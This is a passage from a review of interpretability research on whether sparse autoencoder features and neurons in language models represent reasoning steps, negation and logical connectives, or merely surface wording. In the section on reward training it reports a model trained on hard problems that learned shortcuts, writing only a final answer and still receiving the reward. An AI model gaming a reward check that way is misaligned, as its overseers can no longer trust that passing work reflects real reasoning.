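Two further checks suggest that the features aren't an artifact of one SAE. At each of five other layers, the 200 selected features had close matches more often than random features did (39.5 against 24.0 per cent at layer 15, for example). Galichin and colleagues also used ReasonScore to rank features in a Nemotron reasoning model, and found some with similar activation patterns.

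### Features of whole steps

Using a list of words to select features makes the selection depend on wording, whatever later tests show. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, avoid this by training an SAE without a list. They also argue that a single token is the wrong unit, because the same token plays different roles in different places.

They used traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a smaller relative of the model above, on 500 mathematics problems. They split each trace into steps at line breaks and recorded the residual stream at each break, giving one vector per step. They then trained an SAE with only 2,048 features on these vectors, arguing that reasoning behaviours are far less varied than language. They also proved that such an SAE recovers the true behaviour directions if each vector is a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular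 directions plus a little noise. The proof is useful, but it assumes that behaviours are directions, which is a large part of what supporters of the view need to show.

Training used no labels. Afterwards, GPT-5 labelled each step as reflection, backtracking or other, and Zhang and colleagues identified the features most active for each label. On a two-dimensional map of the feature directions, the reflection features were close together, as were the backtracking features, while the features for other steps were scattered. The reflection and backtracking groups overlapped considerably. Long and short responses also formed separate clusters.

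To steer, they dropped features that were active for several behaviours and averaged the remaining reflection features into one direction $w$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the residual stream at the end of each step:

$$h' = h - w(w^{\top}h)$$

Adding the second term instead of subtracting it amplifies the behaviour. On AIME 2025, the unsteered model wrote 90.5 reflection steps on average. The number fell to 58.6 under the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 under the strongest amplification, and intermediate strengths gave numbers in between. The same directions, learned from mathematics, also worked on other subjects. On KnowLogic, a benchmark of commonsense and logical reasoning, amplification raised the number of reflection steps from 35.6 to 51.0, and suppression lowered it to 26.0.

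This is good evidence that something in the model controls how often it reflects. Because $w$ is an average, the result is evidence for a group of features rather than a single feature.

The labels and the choice of where to read and steer the model also make it hard to separate reasoning from wording. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5's labels agree more than 85 per cent of the time with a plain keyword search for phrases such as "Wait" and "make sure". That makes the labels reliable, but it also means that counting reflection steps is close to counting those phrases. They read and steered the model in the last layer, at the line break, where the model uses the vector to predict the first token of the next step. A feature that only predicts the word "Wait" would therefore pass as a feature for reflection. Reading an earlier layer, or a token in the middle of the step, would help to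 tell the two apart.

To find a confidence direction, they looked for the features that, when added, made the model's next-token predictions most certain, without using keywords or labels. Steering with these features cut reflection steps on AIME 2025 from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Steps began less often with "Wait" and more often with calculation. Accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20.0 per cent, a difference of one question out of 30.

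This seems to conflict with the effect of the word ban, which cut a larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than half. One likely reason is that the ban blocked words for conclusions and contrasts as well as hesitation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained for reasoning, and traces hesitation words to 2.4 per cent of the features that describe the difference. Removing these features shortened the responses, often without affecting accuracy, which fits the idea that much visible hesitation is unnecessary. However, there are about 5,600 of these features, not a single feature for hesitation.

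### One feature for one strategy

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, use one feature at a time, choosing one for each of five strategies: restating the problem, planning, backtracking, verifying by another method, and trying out an assumption. Their first filter keeps a feature only if at least two of the ten words it promotes most are keywords for the strategy. This reduces 65,536 features to a few dozen. They then steer with each candidate on 50 sample responses and keep the one that works best.

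The filter relies on wording even more openly than ReasonScore does, but Fang and colleagues included a comparison that the other studies lack, in which they raised the probability of the keywords directly, without changing any feature. Language models then judged whether the steered text showed the strategy more explicitly than the unsteered text. Across two models, steering single features succeeded in 76 per cent of cases on AIME problems, and boosting the keywords succeeded in 41 per cent. For verification in the Llama model, the rates were 76 and 27 per cent.

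So these features do more than make a few keywords more likely, which is probably the best reply to the charge that they reflect only wording. The reply is incomplete because a feature could promote a whole style of phrasing that the keyword list only samples, and judges who look for an explicit display of a strategy may reward that style. However, Fang and colleagues report that choosing a strategy for the model could correct wrong reasoning and raise accuracy by 7 points, which a change of style alone would be less likely to do.

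All of these experiments used small models. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two SAEs for the full 671-billion-parameter R1, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Goodfire found features for backtracking and other behaviours typical of reasoning models. The paper presents only a few selected examples, so it shows that such features can be found at that scale, but not how common or clean they are.

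In Goodfire's experiments on R1, the effect of steering a feature depended on when the steering began and did not always grow with its strength. Steering from the start of the trace failed. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", and more than 95 per cent of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". For some features, stronger steering made the model return to its original behaviour before its output broke down. Goodfire suggested that R1 somehow detects the disturbance and corrects for it, but had not investigated this systematically.

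### What reward training changes

Developers often train reasoning models with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely. If features track steps of reasoning, this training should strengthen those features.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines whether the difficulty of the training problems matters. The study sorted problems by how often Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them in eight attempts, then trained separate copies of the model on easy problems, medium problems, and hard problems, which the model had never solved. It applied a single frozen SAE to all the copies, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout, and used ReasonScore to measure how closely each feature was tied to reasoning words as training went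 on.

Training on easy problems produced 5 new reasoning features that training on the other two groups did not. Medium problems produced 4 such features, and hard problems produced 35. If ReasonScore measured reasoning, the model trained on hard problems should have done well, but it averaged 30.9 per cent over five benchmarks, against 36.7 per cent for a model trained on all the problems. Some of the hard problems taught it shortcuts. In one geometry example, the model wrote only the final answer and still received the reward.

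Medium problems strengthened features for conclusion connectives, for words that verify a proof and for first-person phrases that introduce a derivation. Hard problems often weakened such features and strengthened others for subscripts and for the letters that label points in a diagram. Most of these features are named after words and symbols, so this study gives more support to features for logical words than to features for kinds of reasoning step.

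The paper also describes a training method that gave more weight to tokens followed by large changes in reasoning features. The average score across five benchmarks rose to 38.4 per cent. All of the gain over ordinary training on the full data came from two benchmarks, and scores on the other three were slightly lower.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) got a different result without using a word list. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, they trained one SAE on activations from 13 stages of reward training and looked for features that had changed. Only about ten had changed much. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Features for connecting text and for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

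Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model raised its accuracy from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5 per cent. But this measure counts an answer as correct only if it is also in the required format. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, accuracy changed only modestly. A feature for the start of a new step is close to what the view predicts, yet here it seems to help the model lay out answers it could already find.

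Du and colleagues found evidence that training changed more than formatting. Another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent with the format ignored. They also identified a small set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially lowered mathematical accuracy, while removing matched formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. This controlled ablation supports the view that the model needs certain features for calculating, but it tested a set of arithmetic features, not a single feature for a logical step.

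### Good steps and bad steps

The discussion so far concerns which kind of step the model is taking. Whether the step is a good one is a separate question, and the one most closely related to validity.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, trained another SAE on whole steps, then trained probes on its features. The probes could predict a step's length, its first word, whether it was correct and whether it was logical. This is the closest this line of work comes to a representation of validity. But a probe can combine many features, so its success doesn't show that a single feature represents a logical step.

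A probe may also pick up something simpler than logic. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes an SAE trained to separate solutions that earned a reward from solutions that didn't. The separation depended largely on whether the solution was complete. A classifier using only word frequencies ranked a good solution above a bad one 75 to 83 per cent of the time, and one using only the structure of the text did so 70 per cent of the time. Any probe for logical steps has to beat baselines like these, because a solution that breaks off halfway is easy to recognise without following the argument.

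## Features and neurons for negation and logical connectives

Logical operators have exact definitions, so it is easier to say what a feature for one of them should do than it is for checking or backtracking, where deciding whether a step counts is partly a matter of judgement. Negation makes a true claim false and a false claim true. A conjunction, "P and Q", is true only if both parts are true. An implication, "if P then Q", is false only if P is true and Q is false.

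Connective words are less exact than logical operators. "And" joins two claims in "9 is odd and 9 is a square", but it means addition in "2 and 3 make 5". "Then" can introduce the second half of an implication or the next event in a story. "Therefore" doesn't express any of these operators, because it marks a conclusion.

### Neurons that promote connectives

Early work on this question studied individual neurons. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) searched the MLP layers of Llama2-7B for neurons related to arithmetic and logic. They identified each neuron by the words it promotes. A neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the model's vocabulary matrix gives a score for every word. Rai and Yao collected the most active neurons while the model solved school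 mathematics problems, and kept those whose top words included enough entries from a short seed list. They then used GPT-4 to assess whether the top words fitted the concept.

This produced 113 neurons for seven concepts: the four arithmetic operations, equality, calculation and "logical connectors". Logical connectors account for 65 of the neurons. The seed words for that concept were "first", "so", "meaning", "therefore", "then", "next" and "hence", some of which only indicate the order of events. The list did not include "not", "or" or "if". One neuron promotes "and", along with its Chinese and Japanese equivalents, but GPT-4 classified it under addition because it also promotes "+" and "plus".

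Knowing which words a neuron promotes is not enough to determine what activates it. A neuron that promotes "therefore" might activate because the premises support a conclusion, or because earlier solutions in the prompt had "therefore" in the same place.

To test whether the neurons matter, Rai and Yao added random noise to their output vectors. Accuracy fell from 16.83 to 4.54 per cent, while noise in the same number of random neurons lowered it to 11.37 per cent. However, a neuron's activation scales the noise. On the standard prompt, activation averaged 2.51 for the chosen neurons and 1.15 for the random ones, so the chosen neurons probably added about twice as much noise to the residual stream. Random neurons with similar activations would have been a fairer control. The test also failed on Llama3-8B, where a little noise in 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23 to under 2 per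 cent.

In a more informative experiment, Rai and Yao replaced the results in the prompt's eight worked examples with unrelated words, as in "21 - 15 = Dawson". Accuracy fell to 7.58 per cent, yet the connector neurons were active slightly more often while the model read the nonsensical examples (240 times, against 226 for the originals). Their activity evidently doesn't depend on whether the steps make sense. Rai and Yao concede that a string of concept words could "fake" this activity.

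### One feature that adds or removes "not"

Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, used SAE features to study negation itself. They had a language model write 350 pairs of short sentences in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. One pair is "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight". This is a much cleaner comparison than mathematics solutions against web pages, because the topic and all the other words stay the same.

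The plainest way to get a direction for negation from such pairs is to subtract. Write $h_i^{\text{neg}}$ and $h_i^{\text{pos}}$ for the residual stream at the start of the verb in the two sentences of pair $i$. The difference-of-means direction is

$$d_{\text{dense}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

with $N = 150$ pairs. For SAE features, Nguyen and colleagues made the same comparison one feature at a time. They ranked each feature $f$ by its average activation on negative sentences minus its average on positive ones, $\delta_f = \mu_{\text{neg},f} - \mu_{\text{pos},f}$. Unlike Cohen's d, this score ignores how much the feature varies within each group. The top $K$ features then give a steering direction:

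$$d_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_{f \in \text{top } K} \delta_f\, w_f$$

When $K = 1$, this is just the direction of one feature.

The two directions usually have very different lengths, so steering both at the same strength would be unfair. Nguyen and colleagues therefore took the best strength for the dense direction, $\alpha_{\text{dense}}$, and set

$$|\alpha_{\text{SAE}}| = |\alpha_{\text{dense}}|\, \frac{\|d_{\text{dense}}\|}{\|d_{\text{SAE}}\|}$$

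If the dense direction has length 10 and works best at strength 4, it adds a vector of length 40. An SAE direction of length 2 then gets strength 20, which also adds a vector of length 40.

Directions of equal length can have different effects. In Gemma-3-4B, a single dimension of the residual stream accounts for 86 to 93 per cent of the dense direction's squared length, though it isn't involved in negation. This probably matters little here, because when Nguyen and colleagues removed that dimension and rescaled the rest to the original length, success rates changed by only 0.4 points on average.

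The model translated a sentence while the researchers added the direction to the sentence's tokens or subtracted it from them. A translation counted as a success if its polarity (whether it affirms or denies) was reversed, the rest of the content was kept, and the text was in the right language and not broken. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the four languages.

| Model | Dense direction: adding / removing negation | One SAE feature: adding / removing negation |
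|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 93 / 94 | 95 / 94 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97 / 95 | 96 / 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 / 89 | 83 / 81 |

A single feature does as well as the dense direction in two models and clearly worse in the third. The comparison slightly favours the dense direction, because Nguyen and colleagues computed it separately for each language but chose the feature using English alone. When they took both directions from English and tested them on longer, more natural sentences, the Qwen feature added negation to 95.3 per cent of Chinese sentences and the dense direction to 84.2 per cent.

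A single feature can be enough to control negation, but it is hard to find. The dense direction worked across many early and middle layers, while steering with the top ten SAE features worked at only three layers in Gemma, five in Qwen and two in Llama. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the ten features at each of those layers individually. Only a small fraction had strong control, so a large $\delta_f$ doesn't reliably indicate what a feature does. Lucky selection is unlikely to explain the final results, since the test sentences used different verbs. Random directions of the same length as the dense one never added a negation, and removed one in at most 8 per cent of cases.

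The three winning features also respond to different tokens. The Gemma feature is active at "not" and "cannot" in English, "pas" in French and "không" in Vietnamese. In Chinese, it is also wrongly active at the word for "very" in 41 affirmative sentences, apparently because that word sits where the negation would be. The Llama feature responds mostly to tokens after the negation, such as the full stop. The Qwen feature responds to both the negation words and the tokens after them.

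All three kinds of feature can reverse the meaning of a translation, so successful steering doesn't show which kind a researcher has found. Adding the Gemma feature's direction probably makes the model's representation of the source sentence resemble that of a sentence containing "not". Later layers then process it like any negative sentence, so the feature need not reverse the meaning itself.

Negating a claim twice gives back the original claim, so a true reversal would use the same operation in both directions. When steering, Nguyen and colleagues had to add the direction to get a negative sentence and subtract it to get an affirmative one. The direction therefore seems to set whether a sentence is negative or affirmative, rather than reverse it.

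The study does report an effect beyond explicit negation words. Across six models, 44 Chinese sentences were translated into English with words such as "unwilling" or "rarely", and subtracting the dense direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them. But the Chinese originals all contain the standard negation word, so detecting that word would be enough to explain the result. The study tests only translation, with Qwen's thinking mode switched off, and not reasoning traces.

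### Detecting a negation and applying it

Answering a question requires a model to use a negation, not just preserve it as in translation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model answered the first question correctly, it gave the same answer to the second in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. The rate was about 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

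Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the worst, at 71 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same model preserves negation in at least 93 per cent of translations to or from English, so it can evidently register a negation and still fail to apply it. The questions are odd, though, and some of the repeated answers may simply come from a model treating the "not" as a mistake.

Yoon and colleagues then traced what negation changes inside Gemma 3-12B. At the last token of the prompt, "not" shifts the residual stream in nearly the same direction regardless of the question's topic (the average cosine similarity to the mean shift reaches 0.853). Subtracting this shared direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. The direction therefore encodes that a negation occurred, but not which answer should replace the original.

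Later in the model, some attention heads retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, others keep the answer within the category of cities, and MLP neurons promote a default answer such as "Paris". The top 1 per cent of these later neurons, 3,533 in all, account for only 39.7 per cent of the neurons' total contribution to the new answer.

This falls short of real negation, which would rule out Madrid whichever city the model favours. The model mostly favours the same answer whatever the original answer was, so it repeats the original answer more often when that is the favoured one. In failed cases, the same components still respond to "not", but more weakly.

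Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier could detect "not" in the residual stream at the negated phrase almost perfectly by layer 4. But six models ranked the right answer above the wrong one on only 45 to 58 per cent of negated prompts, where guessing would give 50. One model's output was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Negation moved the scores in the right direction at least 95 per cent of the time, but in about half of all cases it didn't move them far enough to rank the right answer higher. Part of the problem is that some later attention layers strengthen the ordinary association again. Disabling them raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent.

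When the model handles negation correctly, it mostly turns the negated phrase into something positive. For "not gas", the middle layers promote "solid", which is narrower than the logic requires because a liquid isn't a gas either. Zhou and colleagues also examined about 50 SAE features for each of 20 prompts and could interpret 13 in total. These features promote results of negation, such as "metal" for things that are not gases and "Windows" for operating systems that are not open source. They resemble the neurons for intermediate facts that other researchers have reported, and none represents negation itself.

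### Units built to compute "and not"

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, took the opposite approach and built logical operators into a language model. Fuzzy logic allows truth values between 0 and 1. Each of Oskin's units reads two such values from the residual stream $x$,

$$A = \sigma(w_a \cdot x), \qquad B = \sigma(w_b \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then outputs $AB$, for "A and B", and $A(1-B)$, for "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. These units took a quarter of the feed-forward budget in a model with 125 million parameters, and ordinary neurons took the rest. The model predicted text about as well as a standard one of the same size.

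The trained model used little of this logic. In most units, B stayed close to 0.5, so both outputs were roughly half of A and the unit worked like a neuron with one input. Fewer than ten units in the whole model strictly combined two inputs, and almost all of them were in the first layer. The clearest one separates common function words and punctuation from content words such as "Nintendo". It has the form "A and not B", but it applies to types of token rather than to claims that could be true or false.

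Removing that unit's output changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats, which alters the probability of the correct token by about 0.1 per cent. Oskin then removed the whole direction that separates function words from content words, which increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal length. The model uses this distinction, but many units carry it, so removing one changes little. The figure of 148 is less striking than it looks, because the residual stream has 768 dimensions and a random direction usually captures very little of its variation. Comparing against a direction with as much variation but a different meaning would be a harder test.

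Oskin also trained small networks of these units on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Stacked negations follow the same rule, since they reverse a claim only when their number is odd. Over 15 runs, the share of units that combined two inputs jumped from 0.006 to 0.475 when the network learned the task. In language training, by contrast, the average of $AB$ in the first layer fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the data. Oskin concludes that whether a network keeps such logic depends on whether its training rewards it.

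The parity result supports this well. The fading is harder to interpret, because the average of $AB$ also falls if A is active less often. At one checkpoint, A averaged 0.286, B averaged 0.484, and $AB$ averaged 0.134. If A and B were unrelated, $AB$ would average 0.138, so we can learn little from this average about whether B adds any information.

The built-in "not" didn't help with grammar either. After two passes the model scored 79.0 per cent on a grammar benchmark, against 82.3 for the standard model. It did particularly badly on words such as "ever", which usually need a negation or a question nearby. One likely reason is that each unit works at a single token, while "not" and the words that depend on it are at different tokens. Adding units that keep a short memory of recent tokens raised the score to 81.0 per cent, though this result comes from a single training run.

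### How to tell a word detector from an operator

The sentences "7 is not prime" and "9 is not prime" have "not" in the same place, but the first is false and the second is true. A unit that only detects "not" should be equally active on both, while one that represents the result of applying the negation should differ between them. A unit might also differ because it responds to the number 9, so a researcher also needs to test "7 is prime" and "9 is prime". The activations below are invented to show the pattern.

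| Sentence | Truth | Detector of "not" | Detector of 9 | Unit for true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 is prime | true | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 is prime | false | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 is not prime | false | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 is not prime | true | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Each unit's score is its activation for 9 minus its activation for 7 in the negated sentences, minus the same difference in the affirmative ones. The score is (5 − 5) − (0 − 0) = 0 for the detector of "not", (4 − 0) − (4 − 0) = 0 for the detector of 9, and (3 − 0) − (0 − 3) = 6 for the unit for true claims. Only a unit that combines "not" with the claim it negates can have a nonzero score.

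Testing a unit on four sentences isn't enough, because it might respond to a familiar phrase. The pattern should hold for many claims, and for wordings such as "9 fails to be prime". Ablation can then show whether the model depends on the unit to process negation. If it does, removing the unit should make the model classify "7 is not prime" as true and "9 is not prime" as false, without changing how it classifies the affirmative sentences.

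The sentence pairs that Nguyen and colleagues used can't support this test, since nobody knows whether "We will not finish the chapter tonight" is true. Their ranking compares negated sentences with affirmative ones, the comparison where a detector of "not" does best.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that one neuron applies negation alone. Let $P$ be 1 if the underlying claim is true and $N$ be 1 if the sentence negates it. The sentence is true when exactly one of these holds, so its truth value is

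$$P(1-N) + N(1-P)$$

Each term is one of Oskin's "and not" outputs, and the formula needs both. A single ordinary neuron, which adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero, cannot compute the formula from $P$ and $N$. If it is active for each input alone and inactive when both are absent, it must also be active when both are present. The computation therefore takes at least two neurons, though a later neuron or an SAE feature could represent the result.

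The same design can be applied to implication. For "if P, then Q", a detector of the word "if" would be equally active for all four combinations of truth values, while a unit for the operator would respond differently when P is true and Q is false. None of these studies tested a feature for "if" in this way, or a feature for the validity of a whole argument.

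## The view that these features track wording

Much of the evidence for step features comes from methods that start with a list of words, such as ReasonScore and the keyword filter that Fang and colleagues used. Critics suspect that these features respond to the wording of reasoning text and would activate just as strongly on the same wording in a recipe. The claim concerns SAE features and how researchers select them, so it could be true even of a model that reasons well.

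Ma and colleagues make the most detailed case for this view in an ICML 2026 paper. They first prove that, in a simplified SAE, sparse coding favours a recurring cue over varied content. They then try to show that none of the features picked out by contrastive selection is a reasoning feature.

### Why a cue survives sparse coding

The proof relies on a difference between cues and content. A cue such as the word "wait" is much the same every time, so a single dictionary entry can represent it. A model's text when checking a sum has little in common with its text when checking a proof. Representing the content of both therefore takes many entries, most of them small, and a sparsity penalty removes small entries first.

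To make this exact, Ma and colleagues assume a dictionary of $k$ directions, $v_1$ to $v_k$, all of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. A reasoning activation is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The cue lies along $v_1$ with strength $a$. The content is $b g$, where $g$ is a random vector spread evenly over the other $k-1$ directions, with an average squared length of 1. The sparse code $z$ is the one that minimises

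$$\|h - Wz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the dictionary directions. Because these are at right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each entry. If an entry's true value is $x$, the best choice minimises $(z-x)^2 + \lambda|z|$. For a positive $x$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore takes $\lambda/2$ off the size of every entry, and any entry smaller than that becomes zero.

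A penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$ shrinks every entry by 0.1, and entries smaller than that become zero. A cue of strength 1 keeps 0.9. Content with a scale of $b = 1$ and 100 dimensions has entries of about $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. About a third of them exceed 0.1, and these lose most of their value. With 900 dimensions, a typical entry is 0.033, and usually just two or three of the 900 exceed 0.1.

The theorem puts a limit on how much content energy (the sum of the squared entries) the code can recover on average. Let $u = \lambda\sqrt{k-1}/(2b)$, which is the loss per entry divided by the typical size of an entry. Then

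$$\mathbb{E}\left[\textstyle\sum_{i \ge 2} z_i^2\right] \le b^2\, \frac{2\phi(u)}{u}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The content starts with an energy of $b^2 = 1$. With 100 dimensions, $u$ is 1 and the bound is about 0.48. With 900 dimensions, $u$ is 3 and the bound is about 0.003. The bound is loose, and computing the averages exactly for this set-up gives about 0.15 and 0.0004. The cue keeps 0.81 of its energy in both cases.

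Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for top-k SAEs. With $K$ entries kept, the expected share of content energy is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\right)$$

Keeping 10 entries out of 900 content dimensions recovers at most 19 per cent of the energy. For 10 out of 100, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it sets no limit.

Unlike the simplified version, a trained SAE has to learn its directions, which overlap, and its encoder computes the entries in one step rather than solving a minimisation problem for each input. Ma and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't fully describe SAE training, or how a computation spreads over layers and tokens.

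The theorem's more important assumption is that content has no structure, meaning that all its directions are equally strong and none recurs more than another. If every check shared one stable direction, that direction would survive exactly as the cue does, because the same mathematics applies to cues and concepts. The proof by Zhang and colleagues assumes that such shared directions exist, while Ma and colleagues assume that there are none apart from the cue. The two proofs are compatible, and only experiments can show which assumption fits a real model.

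### What a feature has to do to pass

For Ma and colleagues, a genuine reasoning feature must meet three criteria. It must be more active on reasoning text than on other text. It must stay inactive on text without reasoning, even when that text has the same words and phrases as reasoning text. And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning.

Contrastive selection addresses the first criterion. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d and required a d of at least 0.3, a statistically significant difference, and stronger activation on a random reasoning text than on a random ordinary text at least 60 per cent of the time. The 100 highest-ranked features went on to the next test.

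They did this in 22 configurations, which cover six models, several layers and two collections of reasoning traces. One collection has traces that Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 1,000 hard mathematics problems. The other, called General Inquiry, has about 6,000 questions on subjects from science to everyday decisions. Only one of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a reasoning model. The others are Llama-3.1-8B and four Gemma models.

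The two collections produced quite different shortlists. In the Gemma-3 models, the two lists of 100 shared between 11 and 32 features, depending on the model and layer. A feature for general reasoning should rank highly on both. The low overlap is only mild evidence against such features, because mathematics and everyday questions may require different kinds of reasoning steps. But the shared features that Ma and colleagues examined responded to mathematical notation, formal connectives and phrases about thinking.

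Selection can also make features look better than they are. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, the SAE features that best separated good from bad solutions formed two clean clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means perfectly separate clusters, and 0 means no separation). With all features included, the score was 0.005. The high score came from choosing features for their separation and then measuring that separation.

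### Inserting the words

Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 containing some of the tokens that most activate the feature. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature based on the method that had the largest effect.

| Class | Cohen's d between edited and unedited texts |
|---|---|
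| Token-driven | 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not statistically significant |

Keeping the best of eight attempts should bias the test against the features only slightly. With 500 texts on each side, chance typically shifts d by about 0.06, so a feature would rarely pass 0.2 by chance.

Between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates became more active, depending on the configuration. The next table gives the average effect for seven model and layer combinations from the main experiments and for the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B.

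| Model | Layer | Mathematics traces | General Inquiry traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 17 | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 | 1.04 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22 | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 1.47 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The evidence for Gemma-3-4B is strong. Adding three words to an ordinary text raises the average candidate feature's activation by more than the threshold for a large effect in most of these configurations. The result held at layer 22 when Ma and colleagues ranked the features by how often a random reasoning text activates them more than a random ordinary text does. Of the top 100 features, 59 were token-driven and only 5 were context-dependent.

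The evidence is weaker for the Gemma-2 models. In Gemma-2-2B on General Inquiry traces, 1 feature was token-driven, 7 were partially so, 35 weakly so, and 57 context-dependent. The three token-driven classes together made up 43 per cent, slightly below the range that the abstract gives for the whole study. The activation of most of those 43 features barely changed. At a d of 0.2, a random edited text has a higher activation than a random unedited one only 56 per cent of the time. The words also reproduced only a third of the original difference between reasoning and ordinary text, which had a d of 0.60. Gemma-2-9B gave similar results, with average effects below 0.3 on both collections.

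The reported range therefore includes features that a few words activate strongly as well as features whose activation they raise only slightly. The share also varies with the model. The only reasoning model in the study had the smallest effect in the main experiments, 0.52 on General Inquiry traces, which is still a medium effect. Ma and colleagues tested this model at the layer that Galichin and colleagues studied, with an SAE of the same size, but they selected features by Cohen's d. Their result therefore doesn't directly apply to the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues kept.

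Mean activations can overstate how closely injecting the words into ordinary text reproduces the effect of reasoning text. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the mean activation was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 after injection and 558.3 on mathematics traces. Ma and colleagues describe the last two values as parity. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, so for a typical text, injection closed a little over a third of the gap between ordinary text and mathematics traces. The means match closely because of a smaller number of very strong activations.

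Putting tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for about 70 per cent of the features at that layer. Ma and colleagues do not report a control with nonsense words, so some of the effect could come from an odd opening.

In a separate measurement that involved no editing, Ma and colleagues calculated how much of each feature's total activation fell on the 30 tokens where it was most active. In the main configurations, between 30 and 78 of the 100 candidate features had more than half their activation on those tokens. A feature for a kind of reasoning step should spread its activation over more tokens, unless the model always writes that step with the same words.

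### Searching for counterexamples

Features that three words fail to activate may still respond to a longer pattern of wording. To find out, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration and had a language model search for counterexamples. Each search proceeds as follows:

1. The language model reads passages where the feature is very active and guesses what the feature detects.
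2. It writes five texts that contain no reasoning but should activate the feature, and five rewordings of reasoning passages that should not.
3. The researchers run all ten through the model under study and record the feature's highest activation on each.
4. The language model refines its guess and tries again. The search stops once it has three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds.

The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. A text without reasoning counts as a false alarm if it activates the feature above half that value, and a rewording of reasoning text counts as a miss if the activation stays below a twentieth of it. For a feature that peaks at 600, these thresholds are 300 and 30. The language model then classifies the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound, meaning that something else explains its activity.

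None of the 248 features passed. In the Gemma-2 models, where the injection test had been least conclusive, all 40 features from the 9B model failed, 34 of them with high confidence, and all 40 from the 2B model failed, 36 of them with high confidence.

Feature 4010 of Gemma-3-4B, at layer 22, is a good example. It is active on a trace that begins "First, I need to consider the number of marbles Olivia initially possesses" and then adds two marbles to her seven. It is equally active on a text that begins "First, I need to wipe the table. It is covered in crumbs". When the language model reworded a marble calculation to start with "Start by noting the 7 marbles", the feature became inactive, even though the new text still adds 2 to 7 and gets 9.

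The language model described this feature as a detector of the phrase "First, I need to" that activates on the word "I". That can't be quite right, because attention in these models carries information only forwards, so "need to" cannot affect the activation on "I". The counterexamples hold regardless of the exact description. Most of the other features that the appendix describes for this configuration also respond to stock phrasing, such as "To tackle this effectively", or to formal words like "categorize" and "thoroughly".

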